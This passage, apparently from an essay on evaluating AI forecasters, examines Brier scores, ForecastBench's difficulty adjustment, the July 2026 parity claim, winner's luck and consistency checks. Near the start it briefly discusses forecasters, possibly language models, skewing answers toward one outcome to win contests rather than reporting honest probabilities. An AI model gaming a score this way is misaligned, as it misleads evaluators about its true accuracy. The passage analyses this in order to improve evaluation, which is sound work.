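| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Each gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time but scores worse on average. If another entrant bets on the other party, the honest forecaster never comes first. The Brier score is still proper, because honest forecasts get the best expected score, but this doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best way to win a contest.

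A test that treats the 100 questions as independent would be wrong here. If the party wins, the boldest gambler is ahead by exactly 0.25 on every question, so the standard error of the paired differences is zero and the gambler's lead looks certain. If the evaluator correctly puts all the questions into one group, there is only one observation, which is too few to calculate a standard error.

Real questions rarely depend so completely on one event, but many partly depend on one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model in September 2024 that forecasts American politics in 2025, including whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. A good forecaster would estimate the chance under each possible president and average the two. A forecaster who only wants to come first should assume one candidate will win and answer every question accordingly. The winner of a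 forecasting contest for 2022 said afterwards that he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

It is unclear whether language models do the same, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current ones are consistent enough to do so. But the same problem can arise by chance. If developers enter many models with different political leanings, one will probably lean toward the outcomes that occur, and its score will overstate its ability.

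Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The periods must have different forecast dates as well as different resolution months, so that the 2024 election is still uncertain in only one of them. If the results in each period depend on a separate 50-50 election, the boldest gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period, a quarter of the time over two, an eighth over three and about 5% of the time over ten.

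Mild gambling is much harder to detect. A forecaster who moves every answer from 50% to 60% still has the better score after ten periods 38% of the time. The true gap in scores is 0.01 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a test would need about 780 elections to reach 80% power. Mild gambling also does little damage, but developers who always keep the top-scoring version of a system may repeatedly select for it without noticing.

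Separate periods are also scarce for language models, because a backtest can only cover the time after a model's training ended. Two or three periods are enough to reveal a model that takes reckless risks in its forecasts, but too few to give a useful standard error.

### Thirteen interest-rate decisions

The *Financial Times* test of AI forecasts for the Federal Reserve shows how little a few events can establish. According to Good Judgment, it was a backtest that began in November 2024, with controls to stop the model from using later knowledge. The latest meeting Good Judgment mentions was in April 2026, which makes 13 meetings in all, or 14 if the test included June.

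With 13 independent meetings, a test has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the paired differences. The gap between bots and professionals in spring 2026 was 0.07 standard deviations. The newspaper concluded from the rough tie between the AI system and the market that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because 13 meetings would probably have produced a rough tie even if the system had been slightly better than the market. The system's stated reliance on market prices is better evidence for it.

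Good Judgment's claim that its superforecasters consistently beat the market has a similar weakness. A forecaster who says 100% when the market says 92%, roughly as the superforecasters did before the September 2025 cut, beats the market's Brier score by 0.0064 if the expected decision follows. If it doesn't, the forecaster does worse than the market by 0.154, which cancels 24 such gains. Even if 92% were the correct probability at each of 13 meetings, there would be a 34% chance of no surprises, so a forecaster who is simply overconfident could beat the market for a year and a half. The superforecasters may well have had good reasons for their confidence, but their record is too short to show it.

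One meeting can also decide the result of a comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the prediction market Kalshi's advantage over other forecasters of Federal Reserve decisions came from the September 2024 meeting. The *Financial Times* test of AI began with the next meeting. An earlier *Financial Times* comparison covered 2024 and 2025, which had 16 regular meetings. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes the comparison's finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets. Before relying on this percentage, a reader should recalculate it 16 times, leaving out a different meeting each time.

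Other central banks can add events. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* uses 25 meetings of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. That is better than 13, but the banks often respond to the same changes in energy prices and world trade. Forecasters' habits also carry over between banks. A forecaster who is always more confident than the market that central banks will do what they have signalled will beat it at all four banks in calm times and may do worse than it at several in a crisis. If the paired differences for any two of the 25 meetings had a correlation of 0.2, all 25 would provide about as much evidence as four independent meetings.

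## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Paired differences only work if two forecasters answer the same questions, and often they haven't. New models join a benchmark after older ones have retired, and the superforecasters on ForecastBench made all their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Their average scores then depend heavily on who had the easier questions. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance in a backtest on ForecastBench questions. (He is not the meteorologist who split the Brier score.)

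Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average score by skipping uncertain ones. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09. A question with a 10% chance of "yes" has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so answering any question with a chance between 10% and 90% makes the average worse in expectation, even if the forecaster knows the exact chance. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves the general rule and shows that some honest forecasts are certain to worsen the average. In this example, a forecast between 30% and 70% scores worse than 0.09 whichever way the question resolves. ForecastBench limits such selection by ranking only entries that answer at least 95% of its questions and counting each missing answer as a 50% forecast.

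### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

For market questions, the difficulty adjustment is simply the subtraction of the market's squared error. Suppose forecasters A and B answered different questions:

| | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.01 |

B leads by 0.04 on the raw score, but A leads by 0.03 after the adjustment. B's questions were so easy that B would have scored better by repeating the market price.

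Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model. This treats each score as a sum:

score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + luck.

Least squares estimates all the question and forecaster effects together by minimising the sum of the squared residuals, the parts of the scores attributed to luck. A question's effect is its difficulty, and a forecaster's effect is their adjusted score.

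The fitted model can compare two forecasters who share no questions if other forecasters connect them through questions they have in common. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions from 2024, and an old language model scored 0.13 on the same questions. On questions from 2026, the old language model scored 0.18 and a new one scored 0.14. The old language model did 0.05 worse on the 2026 questions, so the fitted model treats them as 0.05 harder. It estimates that the new language model would have scored 0.09 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters.

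This conclusion assumes that the old model was equally good in both years, but models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages. If the old model's score had worsened by 0.02 for this reason, the later questions would be only 0.03 harder, and the new model would have scored 0.11, behind the superforecasters. According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, but a model can still decline within that year. Using many linking models averages out their individual luck but doesn't remove a decline they share.

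A simpler method, used in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), is to take a system's score on each question and subtract the average score of all the systems that answered it. This needs no market price, but a system looks worse if strong systems answered the same questions and better if weak ones did. The fixed-effects model avoids this problem by estimating the other systems' ability at the same time.

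### When the adjustment is fair

Subtracting the market's score is fair if a forecaster's advantage over the market would be the same on other forecasters' questions. Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that it isn't quite true. When the market's squared error is 0.10 higher, the average entry's is only 0.067 higher, so the adjustment favors forecasters who happened to get questions on which the market did badly. At that rate, 0.023 of A's 0.03 lead over B would come from having harder questions.

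That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts a question as hard whenever the outcome surprised the market. A forecaster who is merely more cautious than the market gains on every surprise. Dominus also grouped questions by how close the price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average entry's advantage over the market was greatest in the group with prices closest to 50%, where it was 0.035 higher than in the group with prices furthest from 50%. Among the 90 entries that were at least roughly as good as the market, the difference was only 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changed their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this bias doesn't much affect the comparison with humans.

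The Forecasting Research Institute tested the whole procedure on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a score ranked them in exactly the right order.

| Score | Rank correlation with true ability |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score (compares a forecaster with others on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
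| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulations included samples in which the market's difficulty estimates differed more than usual from the forecasters' own, and they give good reason to prefer the adjusted score to the raw one. But even with a correlation of 0.91 across the field, forecasters with similar scores can still be ranked in the wrong order, and the dispute over parity is about forecasters close together at the top.

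Murphy's backtest shows how much can depend on the choice of reference. Two AI systems, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, had each entered only one of the two ForecastBench rounds in the test. The market price and Murphy's own system, BLF, covered both. These are their scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better, with 100 market questions in each round:

| | 26 October 2025 | 9 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
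| Market price | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| BLF | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | |
| Foresight-32B | | 81.0 |

Foresight's raw score is 1.5 points higher than Grok's. If the market price is the reference, the two rounds were about equally hard and Foresight still leads by 1.3 points. If BLF is the reference, the November round was much easier and Grok leads by almost 4 points. BLF's advantage over the market in November was not statistically significant, so luck may explain much of the disagreement between the two references. Murphy avoids the problem by comparing systems only on questions that both answered, which is the safest method when there are enough shared questions.

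New entries also need time to collect resolved questions. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding one to its main leaderboard, because the institute found that rankings on market questions are fairly stable by then, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, but only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there. Most of the questions resolved by then are also short-range, so a new entry's first ranking is weak evidence of how good its long-range forecasts are.

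A preliminary leaderboard ranks entries sooner, after at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Its rankings can be unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

### An index that moves by itself

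The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The drop came from *C*, the market's average squared error, which is a term in the index's formula, 100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*)).

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score, *d* | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average squared error, *C* | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
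| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The questions that resolved in between were harder for the market, so *C* rose by 37% and everyone's index fell. The ranking on market questions stayed the same, because *C* is the same for all entries on a given day. But comparing the index across dates is misleading. Cassi's system had a better adjusted score in August (−0.022) than the superforecasters had in April, yet its index was lower, at 76.6 compared with 80.3.

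The drift also changes the percentage gaps between forecasters. In April, Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI entry's 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. Converting the same adjusted scores with August's *C* would have given a gap of about 33%. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score itself, which doesn't have this problem.

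The projected dates for AI to match superforecasters have also moved, partly for a similar reason. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates these dates by drawing a straight line through the scores of the best model at each time and extending it to the superforecasters' score.

| Projection published | Scale | Date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
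| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The last two rows use the same forecasts. They differ because progress that is steady on one scale isn't steady on the other. Improving the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.11 adds 1.5 points to the index, while improving it from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. So if the Brier score improves at a constant rate, the index rises at an increasing rate, and a straight line fitted to its past values gives too late a date. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has no strong evidence that progress is straighter on either scale. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that progress isn't linear on either one.

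Separate projections for the two types of question turned out better. In January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI systems would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August. An AI system matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system passed them on market questions on 29 June. The projection for the combined score was later than both separate projections, probably because the best system on one type of question wasn't the best on the other.

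### The parity claim of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. Four months earlier, it had projected parity for the following spring. The announcement came sooner partly because it used a different standard. The projections were for the date when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score. The July claim was that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, which can happen well before the trend line reaches their score.

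The human forecasts in the comparison come from only 39 superforecasters, who made them on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, and their dataset questions had produced 521 resolved forecasts. The overall score gives the two question types equal weight, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as each resolved dataset forecast.

No current model has answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered. Any comparison between the two is therefore indirect, relying on the market price for market questions and on models released in between for dataset questions. Bastani and colleagues warned in 2025 that the comparison between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 was "fully extrapolated" in this way.

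On market questions, Dominus gives the superforecasters' adjusted score a 95% interval of −0.035 to −0.002 and Cassi's an interval of −0.040 to −0.006. If the two scores are independent, Cassi's lead of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012, so Cassi's system could plausibly be anywhere from 0.020 worse than the superforecasters to 0.029 better. That range is wide, given that the best models have improved by only about 0.015 a year. Related questions would make the true interval even wider.

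Collecting more AI forecasts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the superforecasters' small sample of 57 questions. Even if Cassi's adjusted score were known exactly, its comparison with the superforecasters' score would be uncertain by 0.017 in either direction. Every other AI system is compared with the superforecasters' results on the same 57 questions. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, all the systems look better than they should, so several systems reaching parity in the same month are not independent pieces of evidence.

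The institute's own test of the overall scores gave one-sided *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. A *p*-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that the superforecasters are better. It is too weak to establish a difference, but it is not evidence of equality. Cassi's result is more favourable, because the superforecasters' lead over it was only about a quarter of a standard error.

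These tests would often miss a real difference. If a model's true score is one standard error worse than the superforecasters', a one-sided test at the 5% level will fail to detect the difference 74% of the time. A test with fewer questions has a larger standard error and misses larger differences, so two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable simply because they answered few questions.

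The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged most of this in its announcement, including that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. It also wrote that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than AI superiority, and that its benchmark isn't saturated because AI systems may still exceed the superforecasters' accuracy. The word "likely" in the headline is harder to defend, because a high *p*-value doesn't rule out differences large enough to matter and so doesn't make equality likely.

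### What would show equality

In an equivalence test, an evaluator checks whether the whole confidence interval for a difference lies within a margin. The test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

An evaluator who doesn't fix the margin in advance can calculate the interval first and then choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. On ForecastBench's market questions, the 90% interval for Cassi's system runs from 0.016 worse than the superforecasters to 0.025 better, so the system would count as equal to them under any margin of 0.025 or more. But in October 2025, when the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 was 0.020, the institute wrote that they still outperformed all models. A margin of 0.025 is therefore too wide, as is any other that would count a lead of 0.020 as equality.

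A reasonable margin might be 0.015, which is about one year of AI progress. If two forecasters are exactly equal and answer separate questions, an equivalence test has an 80% chance of success when each answers

*n* = 2 × (2.93 × *s* / margin)²

questions, where *s* is the standard deviation of a forecaster's adjusted score on one question. The superforecasters' interval implies an *s* of about 0.065, so the test would need about 320 independent market questions from each side. With a margin of 0.005 it would need about 2,900. If both sides answered the same questions and their adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.5, half as many would be enough.

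Someone deciding whether to replace human forecasters with a cheaper AI system may only need to rule out that the AI is worse by more than a chosen margin. This is called a non-inferiority test. On the current data, Cassi's system would pass with a margin of 0.016 on market questions, if those questions are independent and the difficulty adjustment is accurate.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to companies and governments, replied to the announcement eight days later. Its main objection was that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human record frozen in July 2024. A good difficulty adjustment would score forecasts from 2024 fairly, but the record's age still matters if people now forecast better than they did then. Superforecasters can use AI too, which Bastani and colleagues mentioned as one reason parity might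 take longer than projected.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. When superforecasters work for Good Judgment, they discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in, and it cites a randomised trial in which teams outperformed individuals. Good Judgment adds that the participants faced many questions under severe time pressure. On average, about eight people forecast each question, while even Good Judgment's most basic commissions use at least 16. The benchmark probably understates what a well-organised human team can do. It therefore can't support a claim that AI has matched the best human forecasting, though it can still support one about superforecasters who work quickly and alone.

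A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the leading entries of 2026, because Cassi combines several models and xAI averaged eight forecasts.

The objection to the choice of questions is harder to settle. Good Judgment says its clients ask about emerging risks and new geopolitical situations, for which there is little data, while half of the benchmark's score comes from standardised data series. The question templates have also been public since the superforecasters answered them, so developers can prepare for them. But these complaints don't explain why Cassi's system ranked higher on market questions. Good Judgment says that language models haven't equalled its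 superforecasters in client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores.

The new human round planned for autumn 2026 could answer several of these objections. If the superforecasters and the leading AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, the comparison will no longer depend on a difficulty adjustment. By early December, however, the institute had apparently published no results. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans. Good Judgment warns that repeating the old design would only produce another comparison that goes out of date. It proposes a continuing contest in which decision-makers suggest the questions, forecasters can update their answers, and everyone can see the forecasts on a public dashboard.

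### Why winners are partly lucky

The top scorer among many forecasters is usually both good and lucky. If 500 equally good forecasters enter a contest, the winner's score will on average be about three standard errors better than the score expected from its ability. An ordinary test that ignored the other 499 would make the winner's lead look highly significant.

If the forecasters differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of true ability in the field and *σ* the standard error from luck. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the winner's true lead over the average entrant is

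observed lead × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

When ability and luck vary equally among forecasters, half of the top forecaster's lead is luck. Asking more questions reduces *σ*, the spread in scores due to luck, so luck makes up a smaller share of the lead. Adding entrants doesn't change that share, but it makes the observed lead larger, so the amount of luck in it also grows.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) points out that the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than most people would expect, because there are many more decent forecasters than excellent ones and only one of the decent ones has to be lucky. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a contest of 50 questions, a forecaster with quite noisy forecasts would beat a perfect forecaster, who knows every true probability,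 24% of the time. In a simple model where each forecaster's luck is independent and normally distributed, the perfect forecaster would come first about 32% of the time against ten such rivals and about 8% of the time against a hundred.

The first AI to pass the superforecasters may do so by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Suppose 20 systems are all truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error. Each has a 16% chance of scoring better than them, and if the systems' luck is independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. Systems that answer the same questions share some of their luck, which lowers this figure.

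Companies also choose which results to advertise. In 2026 FutureSearch reported that its system was first of 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament that was still running, had won the latest two-week contest against 130 others, and was in the 90th percentile on ForecastBench. First place in two contests is much better evidence than first place in one, since a system is unlikely to win both by luck. But a contest held every two weeks produces about 26 winners a year, and each has a reason to advertise the win.

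Good Judgment's own record has similar weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.086 for its superforecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat wins in Alaska. Both sides forecast the same races on the same day, which is a strength of the design. But Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat 52% and the market gave 43%, accounts for about 40% of the lead. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market about the winning Democrats in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan. A single national swing towards the Democrats could have decided all four races, so the lead may be closer to the result of one successful forecast than of 16.

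### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete on about 50 or 60 questions. In summer 2025, a bot from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549, becoming the first bot to reach the top ten. In an article on the result, reposted as Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), Ben Wilson of Metaculus cautions that 60 questions are a small sample and that most contestants are amateurs.

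A year later, an AI won the Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier given this a 15% chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander cites the win alongside the parity announcement.

The win can't show whether the best bots are better than the best people or only equal to them. If the strongest bots and the strongest people were equally numerous and equally good, a bot would win about half the time. The top ten places are better evidence because they don't depend on one entrant's luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of them, including first, on 20 August, shortly before the season ended. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks that AI is now close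 to human performance but compares results like these to exhibition matches.

Comparing seasons gives a rough idea of how much of a forecaster's rank is luck. When Astral Codex Ten looked at the summer standings partway through, two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. In a field of 500, luck alone would produce an average of only 0.2 repeats, so the best entrants clearly have skill. But the other six were no longer in the top ten, and Preseen's bot had fallen from third place to about 40th.

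### Trading profits

Trading profits are another record of success. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying the stake by about 57,000. A trader with no edge, who buys contracts at prices equal to their true probabilities, has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever multiplying a stake by *k*. For example, a gambler who keeps staking everything on fair double-or-nothing bets needs 16 wins in a row to do this well, and the chance of that is 1 in 65,536.

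If the story is accurate and nobody added money along the way, luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried something similar and we heard only from the winner. That seems unlikely, because the founder was one of a small number of people running AI forecasting companies. A full list of trades would be better evidence than the final balance, because it would show how many separate events the profit came from.

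A real edge over Kalshi's prices still doesn't show that the AI predicts better than superforecasters. An AI can profit by checking hundreds of small markets for obvious mistakes, which a person wouldn't have time to do. The founder said that the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that the feat couldn't be repeated at a larger scale. Profit also depends on how much the trader bets and how much others are willing to sell, so it isn't a proper score.

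Another founder, from FutureSearch, said the company was beating the stock market by 25%. This is weaker evidence, because if a portfolio's return typically differs from the market's by 20 percentage points a year, a 25-point lead in one year is only 1.25 standard errors. The founder also said the company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, which would make luck less likely, but gave no trading record.

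### Testing a winner named in advance

The simplest way to remove the winner's luck is to choose the winner first and then score it on new questions, because past luck doesn't carry over to them. An evaluator who names one system and one human opponent in advance makes only one comparison, and so doesn't need to correct for hundreds of entrants. FutureEval does something similar when it selects its team of bots using questions that the professionals didn't answer.

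The next Metaculus Cup, scheduled to run from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), could serve as such a test. An evaluator could compare the summer's winning bot with the summer's best human contestant on the autumn questions that opened after the summer result was known. The bot's developer would have to confirm that it is still the same system, since a new version under the old name would be a new entrant.

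A 50-question test would be good at exposing a forecaster who had won by luck, because an average forecaster who had won by three standard errors would probably fall back to the middle of the field. It would be much worse at ranking two strong forecasters. If their paired differences varied as much as those between bots and professionals did in spring 2026, the test could reliably detect a gap only if it were about six times as large as the one between bots and professionals.

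## Judging forecasts before their events resolve

Many forecasts that people want from language models concern events years away. Some of the most useful questions never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. The gold standard, according to Paleka and colleagues, is to collect forecasts on open questions and score them once the answers are known. An evaluator who can't wait has to rely on weaker evidence: whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, how close they are to those of skilled forecasters, and how well the model does on questions that resolve sooner.

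### Forecasts that contradict each other

The probabilities of related events must obey certain rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys all such rules if and only if nobody can place a set of bets against it that wins whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

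Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give a real example. A model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns:

| Next day's return | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%. Suppose the model's probabilities set the prices of contracts that each pay $1 if their event happens. A bettor could buy the first two contracts for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased contracts pays the dollar that the bettor owes on the third; otherwise, no contract pays. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way.

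A contradiction also guarantees a worse Brier score than necessary, but usually only slightly worse. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win, the two forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26 whoever wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% guarantees an average of 0.25. In the stock example, the smallest change that removes the contradiction improves the average by only about 0.0001.

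Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a test from ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A program takes a question, generates related ones and puts each to the forecaster separately. The researchers score a contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it in a simulated market, where errors near 0% and 100% count for more. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores 0.010, while giving 89% and 1% scores 0.057, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, scored at least 0.010 on more than half of the checks that paired an event with its opposite.

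### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

They then compared consistency with Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with more contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores.

| What must hold | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
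| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best on the platform questions and nearly best on the news questions, so its high correlation is probably not just luck from picking the best of ten checks. Simpler checks were much less reliable. For example, on the news questions, forecasters whose probabilities for events and their opposites were less consistent tended to be slightly more accurate.

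These correlations are rough, because the researchers tested only eight models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. With 15 forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the ten checks combined. A second measure of contradiction, which allows for noise in a forecaster's estimates, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. All the questions resolved within months, so the results don't show that consistency predicts accuracy for forecasts several years ahead.

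A forecaster can pass consistency checks without knowing anything about the events. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. They fail the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. But a forecaster who treats every basic question as a separate coin flip, and so gives 25% to "both" and 75% to "at least one", passes all ten and still has a Brier score of 0.25. Consistent forecasts can also be confidently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A model that has memorised the answers is also coherent, so consistency checks can't detect leakage.

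Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence was much easier to measure because it doesn't depend on luck. The difference in coherence was significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and the difference in Brier scores for only 32. But hardly anyone can predict a stock's next-day return, so differences in accuracy probably came mostly from how carefully the models estimated base rates. Questions about elections or wars depend more on knowledge, so the correlation could be much weaker there.

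A consistency score also depends on the prompt. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold, and even adding a relevant news headline made the model's probabilities significantly less coherent.

Removing contradictions doesn't seem to make forecasts more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a system that asks a model related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and their Brier score didn't reliably improve. Training a model to forecast more accurately can make it somewhat more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and its guaranteed losses on the consistency checks fell by 15%, although it got worse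 at the check on opposites.

Consistency will become less useful as a test if developers train models for it directly, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes, because a model could learn to avoid contradictions without learning anything about the world. The checks are safest for finding bad forecasters, since a model with large contradictions must be wrong somewhere. Passing the checks doesn't show that any of a model's forecasts are accurate.

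### Grading against the crowd

Evaluators can also grade an open forecast provisionally against a market price or a crowd's forecast. In the original design of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues scored each open market question by the squared distance between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. They updated this proxy score every night and replaced it with the real score when the question resolved. They reasoned that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

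If the crowd's current probability is correct, the squared distance between it and each forecast ranks forecasters in the same order as their expected Brier scores, which equal that distance plus a term that is the same for everyone. The squared distance can therefore serve as a proxy score. Suppose two forecasters gave an event 30% and 50% in January, and by June the crowd's forecast is 80%. Their proxy scores are 0.25 and 0.09, a gap of 0.16. If 80% is right, the expected gap between their final Brier scores is also 0.16. The actual gap will be 0.24 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't, so the proxy score removes much of the luck that a single outcome adds to the comparison.

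Using the crowd's estimate as a proxy for the outcome works much less well if the crowd hasn't learned anything since the forecast. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, the market price implies 40%, and the evaluator grades forecasts on the day they are made. A forecaster who correctly says 60% gets a proxy score of 0.04, while one who copies the market gets 0. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.28, so the proxy gives the worse forecast the better score. On a ten-year question, the price may hardly move for months, and the proxy score then mostly measures agreement with the crowd. The proxy is therefore least informative for long-range questions, which most need a substitute for the outcome.

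If the model can read the price, the test becomes circular. Dominus found that copying the price would outscore most ForecastBench entries on resolved questions, and under proxy scoring no other forecast can beat a copied price on the first day. The original ForecastBench filled in missing answers to market questions with the crowd forecast from the due date, which Karger and colleagues acknowledged might seem too generous. A model that failed to answer a newly opened question would therefore have received a nearly perfect provisional score.

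An evaluator can reduce these problems by hiding the price from the model, waiting until the crowd has had important news, and reporting provisional scores separately from final ones. Waiting matters because a crowd's accuracy changes over time. On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that several leading models were more accurate than the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them as events drew closer. Grading those early forecasts against the same day's market price would have penalised the models for disagreeing with a less accurate forecast.

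Forecasts can also be compared with those of other forecasters instead of the market. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that people whose forecasts resemble their peers' tend to be more skilled, and that this similarity can be used to identify talented forecasters before any event resolves. This makes sense if people make different mistakes, because their average is then better than most individual forecasts, and closeness to it suggests skill. Language models may share too many mistakes for this to work well. The four models that Ding and colleagues tested on the World Cup made similar predictions, so a more accurate model would have looked like an outlier.

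### Predicting another panel's answers

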